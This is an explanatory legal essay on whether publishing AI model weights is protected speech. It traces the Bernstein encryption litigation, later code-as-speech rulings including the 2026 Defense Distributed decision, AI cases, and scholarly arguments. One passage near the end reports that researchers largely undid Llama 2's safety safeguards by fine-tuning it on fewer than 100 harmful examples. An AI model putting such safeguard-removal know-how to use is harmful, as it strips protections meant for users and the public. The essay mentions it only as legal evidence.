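# AI model weights as protected speech under the Bernstein precedent

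## What the encryption cases decided and what model weights are

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models. When US officials consider restricting such publication, opponents argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. They rely heavily on a 1990s lawsuit in which Daniel Bernstein, who had developed an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley, successfully challenged federal rules that required a licence to publish encryption software.

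One such reply came in 2024, when the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment warning a federal agency that courts might find a First Amendment problem in export controls on weights. Rozenshtein (2024) disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to exchange ideas but use weights to run machines. Both sides argue from the same few cases, so it matters what the judges decided and what a file of weights is.

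### The tests a court applies

Lawyers distinguish between First Amendment coverage and First Amendment protection. An activity is covered if the Amendment applies to it at all. A covered activity is protected from a particular law if that law fails a court's First Amendment review. For example, a speech given through a loudspeaker at midnight is covered, but a city may still forbid it. Courts still use this distinction in cases about code. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit judges asked whether files for 3D-printed guns were "covered, let alone protected".

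How strictly a court reviews a law that restricts speech depends mostly on what the law targets. A law that singles out speech for its content generally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws pass. A law that targets something other than the message faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden speech no more than needed. The standard example is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The government wanted the cards kept intact so it could run the draft, regardless of what burning them was meant to express.

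A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech in advance, for example by requiring a licence to publish. Courts apply a heavy presumption that such a rule is invalid. They worry that writers will censor themselves to please the licensing office and that officials can hide bad motives behind a vague standard. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a licensing scheme may still survive if the restraint lasts only a brief, specified time, a court can review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case. The government may also stop a publication that would endanger national security, but two justices in the Pentagon Papers case (1971) would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

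### Snuffle and the demand for a licence

Bernstein's encryption method, Snuffle, was built around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into an output of fixed size from which nobody can work back to the input. Federal rules restricted the export of encryption but not of hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd and designed Snuffle to show why. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit decision at the centre of the later argument, describes Snuffle as a mathematical paper, two C programs, and English instructions that amounted to a translation of the programs. The programs filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so they could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

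Bernstein asked the State Department on 30 June 1992 whether publishing any of this required a licence, and the department answered on 20 August, according to *Bernstein v. United States*, Bernstein's dated list of the case papers. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that Bernstein would need a licence to "export" the paper, the programs or the instructions. Under the version of the rules that later reached the appeals court, posting encryption software on a website open to foreigners counted as exporting it, but printing the same source code in a book did not.

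Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June the department conceded that the rules had never restricted the paper, which left the programs and the instructions in dispute.

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, sided with Bernstein in April 1996 in the first ruling to recognise source code as speech under the First Amendment. Source code is a program written in a programming language that people can read. Patel saw no meaningful difference between such a language and German or French, and wrote that it communicates "either to a computer or to those who can read it" (quoted in Brockmeier, 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). Object code is the machine-readable form into which source code is translated so that a computer can run it. Patel counted that as language too, reasoning that "the object program still contains the text of the source program".

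In December 1996 Patel ruled that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government had meanwhile moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, under new rules. In August 1997 Patel ruled that those were unconstitutional too, and the government appealed.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's judgment by two votes to one, on what the majority called a somewhat narrower rationale. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, made no general declaration that code is speech. She first asked whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing scheme as a whole without applying for a licence. He could do so only if the scheme gave officials wide discretion and its rules were closely enough connected to expression.

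The question of discretion was easy to answer because officials could refuse a licence whenever export might conflict with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and they had no more specific guidance.

Fletcher concluded that encryption software "in its source code form", as cryptographers employ it, is expressive. She relied on evidence about that one profession. Bernstein had filed declarations from cryptographers and programmers, and the government had filed nothing to rebut them. On this record, cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations or economists use graphs. They can state a method more precisely in code than in English prose, and a colleague can compile the code and attack the result, which is a form of peer review.

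The government mainly answered that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine without telling its user anything, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. Fletcher's more important reply was that expression does not lose its protection because it has a small amount of function. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, Fletcher noted, and that would not entitle the government to require a license to speak.

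Because the court treated the scheme as a licence to speak, the scheme had to meet the *Freedman* conditions, and it failed them. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. An internal appeal had to end only "within a reasonable time". No court could review the final decision. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately imperil national security, so the judges did not have to apply the exception for such harm.

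Fletcher stressed that the panel's holding was narrow, and she conceded that much software is surely not expressive. The majority also declined to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because the licensing procedure failed under either. Even at its strongest, the ruling condemned a licensing scheme with open-ended discretion and left open whether a clear, reviewable restriction on the same code would be constitutional.

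Judge Myron Bright joined the opinion but acknowledged in a concurrence that source code also controls computers and has no First Amendment protection in that respect. Bright added that the case might merit Supreme Court review. Judge T. G. Nelson dissented, accepting that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas but arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading it. Nelson therefore considered exporting the code to be conduct, closer to handing over a tool than to picketing. The rules also covered encryption hardware and exempted print, which Nelson took as a sign that they targeted function. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were invalid as applied to Snuffle, but not that they were invalid for everyone. All three judges agreed that source code can be expressive, but they disagreed about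 whether it is expressive often enough to justify striking down a whole licensing scheme.

The majority did not decide whether object code is protected, though the decision is commonly misread as holding that it is not. In footnote 15 Fletcher wrote that the panel expressed "no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle involved none and the record had no information on whether cryptographers use it expressively. The judgment still applied to object code, because Patel's order had covered encryption software generally. The panel left that order standing because cutting the source code provisions out of the rules would have meant rewriting them line by line. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) noted that the judgment reached object code and announced that the government would ask for a rehearing.

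### How the case ended

On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit granted the government a rehearing before a larger, "en banc" panel and withdrew the three-judge opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The withdrawn opinion binds no court, including those in the Ninth Circuit, though judges may still find its reasoning persuasive. Patel's rulings do not bind other courts either, because she issued them as a trial judge.

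The government loosened its rules for openly published encryption code in January 2000. Bernstein then asked the appeals court to send the case back, according to the archive index in *Bernstein v. US Dept. of Justice (formerly Bernstein v. Dept. of State)* from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that backed the suit. The court did so in April 2000. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein before the rehearing, but the case history and docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* do not support this. Bernstein renewed the challenge in 2002, arguing that the new rules still burdened researchers. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the rules.

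Because of that promise, Patel ended the case in 2003 without ruling on the new rules. According to the Clearinghouse, she found that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that he no longer faced an injury a court could remedy. Bernstein's own summary on cr.yp.to instead gives the reason as ripeness, meaning that the dispute was still hypothetical. Either way, the case ended in a judgment for the government, not a settlement. The cr.yp.to press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) quotes Patel as saying that Bernstein could return "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement".

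EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, the main case page, ends with the 1999 victory and mentions none of this. That may help explain why people still cite the ruling as if it were in force.

### Junger and Corley

The law blog post *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) named *Junger v. Daley* (2000) as the leading case on cryptography after *Bernstein* was dismissed. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, decided *Junger*. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish encryption programs along with a textbook on computers and the law. The government let him export the book without a licence but required one for the software. A trial judge in Ohio had ruled for the government, finding that people export encryption code overwhelmingly "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

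The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment covers source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about ...". The judges compared it to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. This holding goes further than Fletcher's opinion because it applies to all source code and does not depend on how one profession uses it. The judges left open whether the code was protected, in the sense used above. They called for intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back for a fresh look at the amended export rules.

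The holding's breadth is also its weakness. The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected that everything is an expressive means of conveying information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain how it works, he argued, and robbing a bank teaches people about bank robbery. If conveying information in this way were enough for coverage, speech could not be distinguished from conduct. The comparison to a musical score answers part of the objection, because a score uses a notation that people have agreed on for communicating and a padlock does not. Anything said to be covered under *Junger* should therefore resemble the score.

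In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, whose magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, under a federal statute that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit cited *Bernstein* and agreed that the First Amendment covers code that programmers share with one another, but it still upheld the order against posting the program. It applied intermediate scrutiny, treating the restriction as a "content-neutral regulation with an incidental effect on a speech component". The statute applied to the program because of what it did to a DVD, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading it.

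Unlike *Bernstein*, both decisions remain good law, each within its own circuit. They favor publishers of code on whether the First Amendment covers code. Only one of the three appeals applied an ordinary level of scrutiny to decide whether the amendment protects publishers from a ban, and that court upheld the ban.

### What a file of weights contains

A weight is a multiplier. Take a toy unit with two inputs, 1 and 2, and two weights that start at 0.8 and −0.5. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

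(0.8 × 1) + (−0.5 × 2) = −0.2

Suppose the training example calls for an output of 1, so the unit's output is 1.2 too low. A common training rule moves each weight by a small fraction of the shortfall, multiplied by that weight's input. With a fraction of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.12 to 0.92, and the second by 0.24 to −0.26. The unit now gives 0.92 − 0.52 = 0.40, which is closer to 1. Training a large language model means making corrections of this general kind to billions of weights at once, over enormous quantities of text. The developers choose the arrangement of the units, the data and the rule, but they don't choose the resulting values of individual weights, such as 0.92.

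After training, the weights stay fixed. To answer a prompt, a program loads them, turns the prompt into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights through many layers, and produces a score for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Engineers call this inference.

In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the row of weights that represents the exclamation mark begins −0.1101, −0.0393, 0.0331 and continues for several hundred more entries. A reader could not tell from these numbers that they concern punctuation. The size of larger models makes their weights even harder to read. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Printed at 500 weights to the page, it would fill 140 million pages, compared with four for Snuffle.

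A file of weights is not source code in the sense the encryption judges used. Fletcher defined source code as text that a programmer writes in a high-level language, under strict rules of grammar, and that trained people can read. Nobody writes weights, and they have no grammar. Rozenshtein shows the difference by printing the few lines of Python that define a toy model beside the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but a skilled engineer can make nothing of the numbers without running the model or analysing it by computer.

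A file of weights is not object code in the usual sense either, although both are long strings of digits that only a machine handles with ease. Object code consists of commands that a processor carries out, such as "add these two values" or "jump to this line". Weights are the values that another program's commands operate on, and different programs can use the same weights on different chips. Rozenshtein's description of them as "machine-readable instructions" is therefore loose, whichever side is right about their function. A compiler produces object code by translating a source text, but weights have no such original. The training program does not contain them in another form, and two training runs from different random starting points produce different numbers.

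That last difference makes the most protective ruling in these cases harder to apply to weights. Patel treated object code as language partly because it still contained the text of the source program, and a file of weights contains no program's text. Patel also said that computer language may communicate "to a computer". That reasoning would be easier to extend to weights, but the Ninth Circuit did not adopt it and based its opinion on human readers instead. Developers usually publish an open-weight model with the short program that runs it. That program is source code, so *Junger* covers it directly, but none of the three cases has a holding on the weights themselves.

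## How courts now decide whether code is speech

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled for the first time on whether the First Amendment covers computer code. The case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, concerned files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for all three judges, agreed with the encryption rulings that the Amendment can cover code. But she rejected automatic coverage and required whoever claims it to show that it applies.

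### The ban on gun files

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms at home. One set is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing such files for use by state residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain "digital instructions" to anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence. The ban covers files that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part, even if they are posted online for free.

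The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression. According to their complaint, some files let a user build and alter a digital model of an object, others were ready to feed into a printer, and a few were plain text about federal gun laws. In 2023 the trial judge dismissed the complaint because it included too little about what the files expressed. The judge told the plaintiffs what was missing and offered them a chance to add facts, but they kept the complaint as written and appealed.

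### The five factors

Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone who claims coverage must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. She drew support from *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), in which protesters wanted to sleep in a park near the White House and the Supreme Court said that people who call their conduct expressive must show that the First Amendment applies to it.

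To decide whether code is covered, a court in the Third Circuit now considers:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it and to whom, for example a programmer to another person or a person to a machine;
- the purpose for which it operates, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
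- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not rank these factors or say how much expression is enough. Because coverage depends on the particular use, the same file might be covered when an engineer sends it to a colleague for criticism but not when a customer loads it into a printer.

The Second Circuit's *Corley* decision is a precedent for asking who is communicating to whom. Krause read it to mean that code a programmer addresses to another programmer is presumed to be speech, code addressed to an ordinary user may or may not be, and commands addressed to a computer never are. That reading largely contradicts the trial judge's suggestion in *Bernstein* that a language can be protected because it communicates "to a computer".

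### Why code is not like a musical score

In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score. Krause thought the comparison failed because writing and playing music are always expressive, so a score has no purely functional use, whereas some code does. She added that a score cannot make an inexpressive act occur "by the very fact of its having been written". This second point is weaker, since source code also does nothing until someone compiles and runs it. Her first point is enough to defeat a blanket rule, but it cannot establish that any particular file lacks an expressive use.

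Krause then adopted Orin Kerr's objection that every act conveys information about itself. Kerr's example was kicking someone in the shins, which nobody has a First Amendment right to do. She applied this to software, reasoning that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment and that people harmed by products that run on defective code can still sue.

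Those examples weaken *Junger* less than she implied, because they show that code cannot have absolute protection, and the Sixth Circuit never said it did. The court would have treated the source code of a virus as covered by the First Amendment and then applied intermediate scrutiny, which a ban on spreading it would very probably pass.

### Information and navigational charts

The plaintiffs also argued that their files were speech because they contained information. They relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped pharmacies from selling data about doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The justices wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Krause called this dictum, a remark that the result did not depend on. She noted that the justices had assumed for the sake of argument that the data were a "mere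 commodity", and had struck down the law because the state wanted to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

Krause read *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) just as narrowly. Somebody had illegally recorded a phone call between union leaders about a teachers' pay dispute, and federal and state law forbade passing the recording on. The Supreme Court treated delivering the recording as speech because the purpose was to give the recipient the speakers' words, as a pamphlet would. Those words were already speech of the most traditional kind. Krause concluded that neither *Bartnicki* nor *Sorrell* makes all information speech. Another court could read *Sorrell* more generously, because the justices also said there was "a strong argument" that the prescription data were speech, though they did not decide the point.

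Krause found navigational charts a closer comparison. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable for errors in a mushroom guide. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it called "highly technical tools" and compared to a compass. A pilot relies on a chart much as a hobbyist relies on a printer file, without needing to consider any idea in it.

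But *Winter* was about compensating people harmed by a publication. Krause did not discuss how allowing a pilot to sue over a faulty chart differs from allowing a state to forbid the publication of an accurate one.

### What the court did not decide

The Third Circuit did not decide whether the gun files are speech, because the complaint lacked the necessary facts. First, the plaintiffs did not identify which files the law banned. A text file about the National Firearms Act, for example, cannot program a printer, so the law does not ban it. Second, they asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which gave the judges no facts to assess under the five factors. Krause acknowledged that design and manufacturing files may not fit the categories of source code and object code, but she said the court had no occasion to examine them. The judges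 therefore did not decide which level of scrutiny applies or whether the ban is a prior restraint.

The law remains in force, and Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, describes the decision as a significant victory for the state. The judges upheld the law on one point, rejecting the plaintiffs' argument that the words "may be used" were too vague. Krause answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question that juries can decide. The state won on free speech only because the plaintiffs had pleaded too little.

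The plaintiffs resent the dismissal. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes it largely to "legal technicalities", and Courthouse News quotes Defense Distributed's founder, Cody Wilson, calling it "a purposeful evasion of the question". But the plaintiffs had turned down the trial judge's offer to let them fill the gaps.

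### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026, and on 10 August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) accepts that a government may consider what code does when justifying a restriction, but objects to considering function earlier, when a court is deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. The company's lawyers compare code with threats and incitement. They argue that both can cause real harm, yet the Supreme Court asks when the government may punish them rather than denying at the outset that they are speech.

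The order of the two steps largely determines who has to produce evidence. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers someone who publishes source code from the start, and the government must justify its restriction. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first show that the code is expressive, and if that fails, the government doesn't have to justify the restriction under the First Amendment. The publisher must also plead the necessary facts in the complaint, before either side has to hand over evidence. Defense Distributed argues that for an unfamiliar technology, this could require an expert's level of technical detail at the start of a case.

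This complaint about pleading is stronger than the comparison with threats. Threats and incitement consist of words or gestures addressed to people, so a court can assume that they communicate. But the Third Circuit wanted the plaintiffs to explain whether a printer file communicates anything to anyone.

Defense Distributed also claims a circuit split, a disagreement between federal appeals courts that only the Supreme Court can settle nationwide. The split exists but is narrower than the company suggests. The Sixth Circuit holds that the First Amendment covers source code regardless of how anyone uses it, while the Third Circuit requires courts to consider its use. But the company frames its question around "communicative computer code", which assumes that its code is communicative, something its complaint failed to show. *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit case, was also about source code, and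 the gun files may not be source code.

The company's other support is weaker. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit considered what code does only at the scrutiny stage, but it had also ruled out First Amendment coverage for commands to a computer. In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit remarked that every appeals court to consider the issue had agreed that code is speech, but nobody disputed coverage in that case.

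At least one court outside the Third Circuit has already used the new test. According to Defense Distributed, a federal trial judge in Florida found Krause's approach "persuasive" on 27 February 2026 and denied temporary relief to another group of plaintiffs because their complaint lacked the facts the five factors require. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in that case names San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general as defendants.

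*Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for petition No. 26-184, shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond on 18 September, but the Court requested a response six days later. The Court rarely takes a case without a response, so the request suggests that at least one justice wanted a closer look, but it does not mean that the Court is likely to hear the case. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and as of 2 December the docket listed no new date for the justices to consider the petition.

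Even if the justices take the case, they might not reach the question about code. The petition first asks them to settle a dispute over where the lawsuit belongs. The suit began in Texas, and a judge there transferred it to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit later held the transfer unlawful, but the New Jersey court refused to send the case back. The justices could agree to review only that dispute.

### Rulings about AI systems

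No court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. The closest AI cases concern what a model produces and what its developer must disclose about it.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words and its users' right to receive them. In May 2025, Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the defendants had compared the chatbot with video games and other protected media without explaining how a language model's output was similar.

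Conway also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in the app. This resembles the distinction in *Winter* between a chart and a book. Conway left open whether fuller evidence could show that chatbot output is speech. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no appeals court will answer that question in this case. Even a ruling that the output was speech would not have decided whether the weights are, because a machine that produces speech is not necessarily speech itself.

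*X.AI v. Bonta* (2026) concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, and that California was targeting training data to influence the views X.AI's models express.

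In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found nothing in the law's text aimed at the content of models' output. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products, and applied a form of intermediate scrutiny that courts use for such speech. He found that X.AI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test, but not the likelihood required for an early order. X.AI fell short partly because the record was thin, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticising the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

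Coverage was easier here than in the gun-file case, because a written summary of training data is plainly meant for people to read. Bernal left open whether the law would survive once both sides had produced evidence. X.AI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, predicted a decision by the end of the year. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a July brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, urged the judges to recognise the public's need for more information about AI systems. AB 2013 neither requires nor forbids publishing weights, as CAIDP points out, so the Ninth Circuit can decide the appeal without saying whether weights are speech.

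## Whether model weights express anything

No court has ruled on model weights, so the debate has taken place among lawyers and advocacy groups. It took shape in 2024, when federal officials were considering export controls on open-weight models and California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. Those who deny that weights are speech say that nobody can read them, nobody wrote them, and people use them only to run machines. The fullest reply comes from Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia Law School.

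### Can anyone read them?

Rozenshtein concedes that there is no clear line between speech and non-speech, but he puts weights "comfortably" on the non-speech side because even an expert learns nothing by looking at them. Some advocates of open models accept that factual point. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) co-led the joint comment that Rozenshtein was answering, and in a separate comment of its own, CDT (2024) compared weights to "a very complex machine-readable database" that people cannot comprehend directly. CDT warned that this might matter because the judges in the encryption cases had cared that at least some computer scientists could read the code.

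In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) answers the objection that people cannot read model weights by comparing them to a digital photograph file, which means nothing to a viewer until software decodes it. The same is true of the etchings on a CD. *Corley* supports this point, since the Second Circuit wrote there that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one written in English.

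Unreadability alone therefore cannot put a file outside the First Amendment. But decoding a photograph or the novel returns the picture somebody took or the text somebody wrote, whereas a file of weights mostly holds no finished text. Software has to combine the weights with a prompt to produce an answer, and a different prompt produces a different answer. Paradis concedes that language models abstract their source material far more than an ordinary file format does, but sees no reason in existing doctrine why that should matter. It matters to the comparison because Paradis still has to identify what corresponds to the picture when the file contains weights.

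Researchers have meanwhile become better at working out what happens inside a model. In June 2024, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein) noted that leading experts had needed months just to begin to understand one medium-sized model. One difficulty is that some of a model's neurons, the small units that do its arithmetic, respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers try to separate these concepts with tools such as sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

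Any implications for free speech law are inferences. Progress of this kind undercuts any claim that weights must stay opaque. It is weaker evidence that weights are speech, because researchers study neurons with software, usually while the model is running, and Rozenshtein had already made an exception for computer analysis. People can also understand something without receiving a message through it, as biologists do when they work out what a gene does.

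### Did anyone write them?

Salib and his co-authors, all law professors, stress authorship equally. They say that "no human writes" weights because an automated process sets the values. They apply a test that the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct, which requires that someone meant to convey "a particularized message" and that viewers would probably understand it. That test is stricter than current law. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court said that protection does not depend on a narrow message that can be summed up, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings as an example. But Pollock meant to make a painting, so it is still an open question what a developer means to express through weights.

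Paradis argues that developers express themselves by choosing the training data, often with great care, and compares them to editors. The main authority for this argument is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. To guide those courts, a majority added that "expressive activity includes presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others".

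In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) acknowledges that the ruling did not strictly depend on this passage, but extends it to AI companies. Barthold defends what models produce and says little about the weights themselves. The argument applies to weights only if the developer's editorial judgment survives training.

Simple arithmetic shows part of what gets lost. The toy unit described earlier began with weights of 0.8 and −0.5. After one example, with inputs of 1 and 2 and a target of 1, its weights were 0.92 and −0.26. Suppose the developer had instead chosen an example with inputs of 2 and 4 and a target of 0.2. The unit's output would have been (2 × 0.8) + (4 × −0.5) = −0.4, which is 0.6 too low. The same training rule would then have given:

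0.8 + (0.1 × 0.6 × 2) = 0.92

−0.5 + (0.1 × 0.6 × 4) = −0.26

The two examples produce identical weights, so nobody could tell from the weights which one the developer had picked. Large models memorise some passages word for word, but training mostly keeps patterns and discards the items. On a social media feed, by contrast, each post stays visible and a reader can see what the platform put first.

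The patterns a model learns can still carry a slant from the selection of its training data, which appears as a tendency in its output. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC. Chinese officials audit training data for this reason, and developers there remove material the government dislikes.

How much of a developer's viewpoint survives in the weights depends on how selectively the developer chose the training data. A developer who trains a model on one television network has plainly chosen a viewpoint, but it is harder to say what viewpoint a developer has chosen by training on much of the public internet. Salib and colleagues observe that companies design general models to be able to say almost anything, including things the company rejects. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that Paul is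 the best Beatle when everyone at the company disagrees.

Barthold replies that the organisers of the St Patrick's Day parade in *Hurley* let almost everyone march, and the Court still treated the parade as their expression. But spectators at a parade can see the marchers, while someone who receives a file of weights sees none of the model's output until they supply a prompt.

The choices developers make when they shape a model after this first stage look more like opinions. Barthold quotes OpenAI as saying that it tries to "imbue" its models with its principles and values. But not all of that work ends up in the weights. One of Barthold's examples is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Paradis attributes those images to software that rewrote users' prompts behind the scenes, and someone who downloaded only the weights would not receive that software.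 Safeguards in the weights themselves are easy to remove. CDT describes an experiment in which researchers largely undid those of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, by training it further on fewer than 100 harmful examples. This makes it harder to argue that people download the model to receive the developer's views, but it does not prove that the developer expressed nothing, since a reader can also tear pages out of a book.

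*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that speech requires a human who intended the particular message. Its example is black cloth, which is speech when worn as an armband in protest but not when a garment factory throws it away as scraps. Yet the paper also describes a model as a "representation or abstraction" of its developers' choices about data and filtering, which is close to Paradis's claim.

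The Supreme Court has not said how much human choice is enough to make something expressive. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Judge Conway relied on that opinion when she declined to treat Character.AI's chatbot output as speech.

Paradis's other analogy, to copyright, is weaker. Copyright law protects a compilation because of the compiler's "choices as to selection and arrangement". But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think that weights may be purely functional and so may have no copyright. Weights without copyright could still be protected speech, since the government may not forbid a newspaper to report facts even though nobody holds copyright in them. However, the doubt about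 copyright means that Paradis cannot rely on copyright law to show that a developer's choices carry through to the weights.

### Data or instructions

Paradis also objects to treating weights as code. An AI system contains algorithms, which tell the computer what to do, and a model, which is the data the algorithms work on. Courts have let governments punish people for circulating instructions on tax evasion or drug manufacture, usually under intermediate scrutiny, and Paradis would treat most algorithms the same way. But the data in a language model encode an enormous body of human speech. Paradis therefore calls the weights "pure speech" and would apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at their size, development or distribution. This claim covers only language models, so a protein-folding model would receive whatever protection scientific data receive.

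Mark and Scher (2025), who want the government to restrict dangerous models, draw the same distinction in *Governing AI R&D* but reach the opposite result. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with each other, whereas nobody discusses weights one number at a time. Their view fits the encryption cases better than Paradis's does, because those cases turned on source code that people read. However, they overstate their support when they write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, since Fletcher expressed no opinion on it.

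Paradis is right that weights are data and not commands, but this does little to settle whether they express anything. Rozenshtein compares weights to the raw output of a seismograph, which is also meaningless to look at but might still deserve protection as science. He distinguishes the two because scientific data describe something in the world, whereas people mainly use weights to make a computer produce something. That distinction makes use decisive, and in the Third Circuit use now bears on First Amendment coverage. Krause's navigational charts, which pilots use as tools, were also data. A court that followed *Junger* would first have to find that people communicate through weights as musicians do through a score, and would consider function only afterward.

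Paradis's premise also fits some kinds of training better than others. Developers now train models partly by reward, for example by giving a high score when the model writes a program that works. The resulting changes to the weights reflect success at a task and need not encode anybody's speech.

Some defenders of open models accept that weights direct machines but claim they are protected anyway. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, written for the pro-technology Abundance Institute, use an analogy from Judge Patel's 1996 ruling, which held that the music on a player-piano roll is no less protected for being "wholly functional". But a roll plays one tune, which a composer chose. The argument also conflicts with *Corley*, which denied coverage to commands addressed to a computer.

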